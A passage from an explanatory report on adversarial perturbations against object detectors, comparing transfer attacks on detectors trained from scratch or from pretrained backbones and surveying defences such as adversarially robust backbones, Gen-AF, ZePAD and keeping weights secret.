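| 270,000 | 39.5 | 40.8 | 41.0 | 42.3 |
| 360,000 | 40.6 | 40.9 | 41.8 | 42.3 |
| 450,000 | 40.7 | 40.9 | 42.2 | 41.9 |
| 540,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 42.2 |

After 180,000 steps, or about 24 passes through the training images, the detectors trained from scratch were still about 3.5 points behind. After three times as many steps, they had caught up and were slightly better at placing boxes precisely, scoring 0.8 to 1.0 points higher when a correct box needed an IoU of at least 0.75.

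The result also held for a Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone, which reached 35.2 from scratch and 35.6 with pretraining, although it took even longer to train. VGG-16 was often the most damaging source classifier in the detector experiments, so these two detectors would be particularly useful for a transfer test.

Besides training for longer, He, Girshick and Dollár had to change the normalisation, because a detector that starts from random weights can't reuse a classifier's batch normalisation settings. They either used group normalisation, which doesn't depend on the number of images processed together, or computed the batch statistics across several GPUs. They made the same change in the pretrained detectors, so both versions use the same normalisation.

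The accuracy problem would return with smaller datasets. On PASCAL VOC, a Faster R-CNN reached 82.7 mAP with pretraining but only 77.6 from scratch, even though the from-scratch version trained for eight times as many steps. With 10,000 COCO images, the pretrained and from-scratch versions scored almost the same, at 26.0 and 25.9, but with 1,000 images the pretrained version scored 9.9 and the from-scratch version about 3.5.

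Detectors trained from scratch on COCO may also be less protected than the classifiers in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Those classifiers learned from narrow collections, such as photographs of flowers or cars. COCO shows everyday scenes with about seven labelled objects each, and many of these kinds of objects also appear in ImageNet. He, Girshick and Dollár point out that a detector trained from scratch has to learn the edges and textures that pretraining would otherwise supply. If it learns similar textures from COCO, a feature-space attack on a classifier's middle layers could still harm it.

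### Why YOLO and Faster R-CNN are a poor substitute

No one seems to have published measurements of how perturbations made on an ImageNet classifier affect YOLOX or any other detector known to have been trained from scratch. It also appears that no one has trained the same detector with and without pretraining, then attacked both versions from the same classifier. The closest evidence comes from perturbations made on other detectors.

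*A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2022) sorted more than 40 detectors by backbone. Over 80% had a ResNet or a close relative. The rest had a modified ResNet or a backbone of their own design, as YOLOX does. Perturbations transferred better between detectors with the same kind of backbone. But YOLOX differs from the ResNet detectors in both design and starting weights, so either could explain poor transfer to it.

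Their own attack starts from perturbations made on detectors with VGG-16 and ResNet backbones. It then combines and alters them over many rounds, keeping the versions that do the most damage when tried on the target. This attack succeeded against YOLOX, so training from scratch doesn't make a detector hard to fool. But because the attack repeatedly tries perturbations on the target, the result doesn't measure transfer.

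Success rates for attacks transferred from YOLO models to Faster R-CNN vary widely with the type of attack. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested adversarial patches, printed patterns meant to hide pedestrians from a detector. Patches made on three YOLO models succeeded against Faster R-CNN only 4% to 30% of the time. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* reported the 80% success rate against Faster R-CNN mentioned earlier, using perturbations made on YOLOv8x, which also misled a detector with a Swin transformer backbone. Because a patch changes a small area heavily and the YOLOv8x perturbations changed the image only slightly, neither figure shows how much the starting weights matter.

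*AdvSerial* also found that transfer depended on direction. Patches made on Deformable DETR, a transformer detector, fooled YOLO models about 74% of the time, but patches made on YOLO models fooled Deformable DETR only 16% to 62% of the time. Shared weights alone couldn't produce this difference, because sharing is symmetric. The paper attributes it to differences in the detectors' heads and training losses.

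*A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) lists several kinds of transfer that researchers should test separately, including transfer to a different image resolution, training dataset, backbone or detection algorithm. Replacing Faster R-CNN with YOLOX changes at least the resolution, backbone, algorithm and data augmentation at once. The survey does not list transfer to a model with different starting weights.

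Comparing a detector trained from scratch with pretrained ones could be misleading. YOLOv3's backbone started from ImageNet weights, yet in the COCO tests by Lu and colleagues, it kept a higher score than the other four detectors, whichever classifier the researchers attacked. If it had been trained from scratch, this result would have looked like good evidence that detectors without ImageNet weights are safer.

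A better pair among existing detectors would be YOLOv3 and the version of YOLOX with the same Darknet-53 backbone. An attacker could make perturbations on the Darknet-53 ImageNet classifier and try them on both. The two detectors still differ in their heads, augmentation and length of training.

The Mask R-CNN pairs trained by He, Girshick and Dollár avoid those differences. A full test would use two ImageNet classifiers with the same architecture, trained on the same photographs from different random starts. Classifier A supplies the starting weights of the fine-tuned detector, and classifier B supplies nothing. These invented numbers show the share of its mAP that each detector might lose:

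| Source of the perturbation | Fine-tuned detector | Detector from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 60% | 35% |
| Classifier B | 45% | 35% |

Both classifiers do equal damage to the detector trained from scratch, so A isn't simply a stronger source than B. The extra 15 points that the fine-tuned detector loses to A would then come from the shared weights. The 10-point gap between the detectors under classifier B would come from other effects of pretraining, such as features learned from the same photographs, or from the fine-tuned detector being more fragile in general. The remaining 35% would be unrelated to the detector's pretraining and would include the effects of a common architecture, similarities between COCO and ImageNet, and any damage that random noise of the same size would do.

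The length of fine-tuning would matter too. The fine-tuned detector would need 540,000 steps to match the training length of the one trained from scratch. Most builders stop much earlier, because the pretrained ResNet-50 detector gained only 0.8 points between 180,000 and 540,000 steps. A fair test would therefore try the perturbations on the fine-tuned detector at both step counts.

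## Can the choice of backbone protect a detector?

A well-chosen backbone can make a detector much harder to fool, but it usually also makes the detector less accurate on clean images. Builders can start from a backbone that already resists perturbations, use a fine-tuning method that removes inherited weaknesses, or use a backbone that attackers don't have. Only the first option has much evidence from object detectors. Even for that option, nobody appears to have measured how well perturbations made on an ordinary ImageNet classifier transfer to the protected detector.

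### Starting from a robust backbone

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a network resist perturbations. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a small loss on clean images. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even under the worst perturbation within the budget:

minimise over θ the average of max L(f(x + δ), y), with every value of δ within ε

Each step of adversarial training attacks the current network, often with a few iterations of PGD, then updates the weights so that the network's output is correct on the perturbed images. The attack has to run again for every batch because old perturbations stop working as the weights change.

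Earlier defences started from an ordinary ImageNet backbone and used adversarial training only on the detection data. Li and colleagues argue that detection datasets are too small for this, and propose a different recipe:

1. Start from a backbone that has already had adversarial training on ImageNet.
2. Train the whole detector adversarially on the detection data, with a learning rate for the backbone that is a tenth of the rate for the other layers.

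With a shortcut, the second step takes about as long as ordinary training. Each pass through the network supplies the gradients for both the pixels and the weights, so the attack needs no extra passes. Full adversarial training with ten PGD steps took about ten times as long and gave almost the same result.

These are the AP50 scores for Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, under white-box attacks with a budget of 8:

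| Training | Clean | Attack on labels | Attack on boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 |
| Adversarial, robust backbone and new recipe | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 |

The new recipe also changes the optimiser and the backbone's learning rate, but the backbone accounts for most of the gain. With the old optimiser and learning rate, the robust backbone alone raised the score under the label attack from 19.0 to 29.0 and the clean score from 58.5 to 64.7.

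Fine-tuning can also destroy the inherited robustness. With the new optimiser and the full learning rate, the detector with the robust backbone scored 21.2 under attack, hardly better than the 20.0 with an ordinary backbone. Freezing the backbone gave 30.0, and the reduced learning rate gave 32.2. A detector can therefore inherit resistance as well as weaknesses from its pretrained weights, provided that fine-tuning doesn't change them too much.

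Adversarial pretraining on ImageNet takes three to four times as long as ordinary pretraining, although builders can download finished weights. Longer adversarial training on the detection data does not make up for skipping it. When Li and colleagues trained detectors with ordinary backbones for up to ten times as long, the detectors' robustness levelled off well below that of the new recipe. The larger drawback is lower accuracy on clean images, where even the best robust detector scored about ten points less than the ordinary one.

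### Does the backbone matter more than the head?

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on COCO with a budget of 4. They used Faster R-CNN, FCOS (a one-stage detector) and DN-DETR (a transformer detector). All the detectors in this table had adversarial training, and the scores are AP50 under the label attack:

| Detector | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 | Robust ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|
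| Faster R-CNN | 18.6 | 25.5 | 32.4 |
| FCOS | 17.7 | 25.2 | 31.7 |
| DN-DETR | 18.4 | 27.7 | 32.0 |

With the same backbone, the three designs differ by at most 2.5 points. Replacing the robust ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network of similar size, adds between 4.3 and 6.9 points. Part of that gain may come from better adversarial pretraining rather than the architecture. Faster R-CNN scored 29.8 and 32.4 with two versions of ConvNeXt-T that had different adversarial pretraining.

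A possible reason is that perturbations grow as they pass through a network, so it helps to suppress them early. Li and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-50 classifier by adversarially training either its earlier or its later half and freezing the other. Accuracy under attack was 38.6% with the earlier half trained and only 9.9% with the later half trained.

### Would it stop perturbations made on ordinary classifiers?

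The attacks on these detectors were white-box, so the scores show where robustness comes from but not how much it reduces transfer. They do suggest a lower limit on a detector's score under transfer, because a transferred perturbation should rarely do more damage than a strong direct attack with the same budget. The robust Faster R-CNN kept 46% of its clean score under the direct label attack at a budget of 8, while the ordinary RetinaNet in Naseer and colleagues' tests kept 42% under perturbations transferred from VGG-16 at the same budget. The detectors and datasets differ, but a robust detector would probably lose less to transfer than an ordinary one.

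Tests on ImageNet classifiers support this. *Defense That Attacks* compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same architectures, using four small networks as sources and eight large ones as targets. The attack used momentum and averaged gradients over copies of the image at different brightness levels, with a budget of 16. The table shows average accuracy in percent:

| Source | Target | Clean | After the attack | Share lost |
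|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 78.3 | 32.9 | 58% |
| Ordinary | Robust | 64.3 | 48.1 | 25% |
| Robust | Ordinary | 78.3 | 26.6 | 66% |
| Robust | Robust | 64.3 | 13.2 | 80% |

Perturbations made on ordinary classifiers did much less damage to robust targets than to ordinary ones. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found even less transfer at a budget of 4. Perturbations made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a robust model with the same architecture on only 0.4% of images. An attacker with only ordinary ImageNet weights would therefore be at a disadvantage against a robust backbone.

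### What if the attacker also has a robust classifier?

An attacker can download robust weights too. In the table above, the most damaging combination by far is a robust source with a robust target. The robust targets had lost some clean accuracy to become robust, but they did worse than ordinary networks against perturbations from a robust source.

The perturbation budgets partly explain this result. The robust classifiers in *Defense That Attacks* were trained against perturbations of at most 2, while the attack used a budget of 16. In *Shared Vulnerabilities*, the weakness that robust classifiers share was modest for small perturbations but serious for large ones. Perturbations made on one robust classifier fooled another on an average of 5.8% of images at a budget of 4 and 37.2% at 16.

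Neither study tested object detectors. The closest detector evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who tried perturbations made on one robust detector on others. These are AP50 scores on COCO at a budget of 4:

| Target | Clean | Direct attack | From a detector with the same backbone | From detectors with the other backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ConvNeXt-T | 55.4 | 32.4 | 36.3 (source: FCOS) | 41.0 to 42.6 |
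| DN-DETR, ResNet-50 | 49.1 | 27.7 | 33.9 to 34.0 | 35.3 to 35.9 |

Perturbations made on FCOS did 83% as much damage to Faster R-CNN as a direct attack, while those made on detectors with the other backbone did 56% to 63% as much. For DN-DETR, the figure was 71%, compared with 62% to 64%. Li and colleagues conclude that perturbations transfer more easily between different heads than between different backbones. But even using a different robust backbone prevented less than half of the damage.

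If many developers built detectors on the same robust backbone, a perturbation that fooled one detector might fool many. Researchers already reuse robust backbones in this way. Li and colleagues built detectors on a robust ResNet-50 from Salman and colleagues, and *Shared Vulnerabilities* cites the same source for the robust ResNet-50 it tested. An attacker could start from such public weights without having any of the finished detectors.

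### Removing inherited weaknesses during fine-tuning

The only pretrained backbone suited to a builder's purpose may be an ordinary one. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* considers this case for classifiers. It assumes an attacker who has the public backbone but not the finished network, and who makes universal perturbations with methods such as AdvEncoder or Ban and Dong's early-layer attack.

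Simple defences did not work well. Both attacks still had average success rates above 50% after adversarial training of only the new final layer, because the attacker had an exact copy of the frozen backbone. Removing many of the network's weights weakened the attacks only slightly, until so many were gone that accuracy on clean images was ruined too.

The paper's own method, Gen-AF, has two stages:

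1. Fine-tune the whole network adversarially, with a learning rate of 0.0001 for the backbone and 0.005 for the new layers. An extra loss term keeps the distances between perturbed images in feature space close to the distances between the clean ones, which helps preserve what the backbone learned in pretraining.
2. Disturb each layer's weights in turn and record how much the loss on perturbed images rises. Freeze the layers that matter most for robustness, and fine-tune the least important 20% on clean images to regain accuracy.

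The table shows percent accuracy on STL-10 for a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet with SimCLR, a self-supervised method. The budget was 10. TRADES is a form of adversarial training designed to preserve accuracy on clean images.

| Fine-tuning method | Clean | AdvEncoder | Early-layer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 22.2 | 19.0 | 21.0 |
| TRADES | 50.8 | 50.7 | 50.6 |
| Gen-AF | 68.7 | 62.3 | 65.5 |

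Gen-AF even beat ordinary fine-tuning, which reached 62.8% on clean images. However, the ordinary classifiers in this study were weak. Those with ImageNet backbones reached only 69% to 73% on CIFAR-10, whereas Zhang and colleagues reached 95.5% by fully fine-tuning a ResNet-18 pretrained with ImageNet labels. Better ordinary training might have removed Gen-AF's apparent gain.

Gen-AF was also faster than fine-tuning with TRADES, taking 21 seconds per pass through the STL-10 training images compared with 61. It makes the perturbed training images only once, before fine-tuning begins, which probably explains part of the difference. This could leave the fine-tuned network vulnerable to new perturbations made on its final weights, an attack outside the paper's threat model.

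*Shared Vulnerabilities* shows more directly that adversarial fine-tuning can protect a model against perturbations made on its original weights. It tested a system that answers questions about pictures, using either CLIP's original image network or one of three robust versions. At a perturbation budget of 16, perturbations made on the original CLIP succeeded against it 40% of the time, but against the robust versions less than 1% of the time. The robust versions shared a different weakness, however. Perturbations made on one succeeded against the others 24% to 35% of the time, almost as often as direct attacks (33% to 36%).

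### Combining several backbones

Gen-AF needs a new round of adversarial fine-tuning for every task. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) proposes ZePAD, which needs only one round for all tasks. ZePAD combines three networks. Two start from public backbones with different pretraining and go through adversarial fine-tuning, while the third trains locally on clean images only. Small classification layers on top adapt each network to the task.

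ZePAD gives more influence to the networks that are more confident about an image. If m is the highest class probability that a network assigns, its weight is proportional to

c = m · e^(3(m − 0.5))

Suppose the three networks' highest probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. Their values of c are about 2.99, 0.50 and 0.30, so the first network gets 79% of the weight. The method relies on the clean-trained network being more confident on clean images and the adversarially trained ones being more confident on perturbed images.

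Lei and colleagues tested ZePAD on classification with ResNet-18 backbones and AdvEncoder perturbations at a budget of 10. With 11 ImageNet-pretrained backbones, ZePAD raised average accuracy on STL-10 from 63.7% to 80.6% on clean images and from 36.0% to 71.0% on perturbed ones. They also started from CIFAR-10 backbones, tuned the networks on CIFAR-10 and then used them for STL-10. ZePAD still raised accuracy under attack, from 52.0% to 73.2%.

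With a backbone pretrained on ImageNet, Gen-AF raised clean accuracy from 62.8% to 68.7%. The ZePAD paper motivates its method partly by reporting that Gen-AF lowered clean accuracy from 82.0% to 68.7%, but the 82.0% comes from a backbone pretrained on CIFAR-10 and the 68.7% from one pretrained on ImageNet.

Much of ZePAD's protection comes from using networks that the attacker did not target. In one test on animal photographs, a single ordinary network classified 35.5% of the perturbed images correctly. Combining three networks without adversarial fine-tuning raised this to 59.4%, and adding fine-tuning raised it to 74.7%. An attacker who made perturbations on all three networks at once might do considerably better.

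The drawback is that every image has to pass through three backbones instead of one. A detector would also have to match boxes from the three networks before combining their scores, which is harder than averaging class probabilities. Gen-AF and ZePAD have no published results for object detection.

### How much does secrecy help?

Keeping the finished detector's weights secret prevents direct attacks, which greatly benefits an ordinary detector. In Liu and colleagues' DenseCLIP experiment, a direct attack did far more damage than perturbations made on the detector's public starting weights. Secrecy is less reliable against stronger transfer attacks, since Lu and colleagues nearly disabled a Faster R-CNN with perturbations made on VGG-16, which shared no weights with the detector.

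An unusual architecture gives some protection, but less against perturbations made on robust classifiers. In *Defense That Attacks*, an ordinary vision transformer classified 83.8% of clean images correctly. Perturbations made on three ordinary convolutional networks reduced its accuracy to 44% to 60%, and those made on robust versions of the same networks reduced it to 30% to 40%. Knowing the target's family still helped the attacker, because when source and target were both DenseNets, both EfficientNets or both vision transformers, perturbations from the ordinary source harmed an ordinary target more than those from the robust one. Hiding the architecture therefore makes it harder for an attacker to pick the best source, but the attacker can still do well with a robust classifier.

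The attacker may not need a robust source model either. *Shared Vulnerabilities* reports that OPS, an attack designed to transfer well, fooled ordinary targets 93% to 97% of the time when it used an ordinary ConvNeXt. In the same paper, PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled other ordinary classifiers only 6% of the time at a perturbation budget of 16, while PGD on a robust Swin transformer fooled three ordinary classifiers of other designs 68% to 79% of the time. General distortion of the images may explain some of these errors, but the builders of a secret detector would face them whatever their cause.

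Trying many sources, as in the deepfake study by Mamede and colleagues, helps an attacker most when they can see the detector's output. They could test each perturbation on a public image recognition service, but with a camera whose output they can't see, they would have to choose one in advance. Switching at random between several secret backbones might make that choice harder, but *Shared Vulnerabilities* argues that this fails if the backbones have the same weaknesses.

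Developers could keep a backbone's weights private by training a common architecture on ImageNet from a new random initialization, but it would still be trained on the same images as the public classifiers. Pretraining on different data may help more. In Gen-AF's tests, the protected classifiers resisted perturbations more easily when the attacker's backbone had been trained on a different dataset from theirs.
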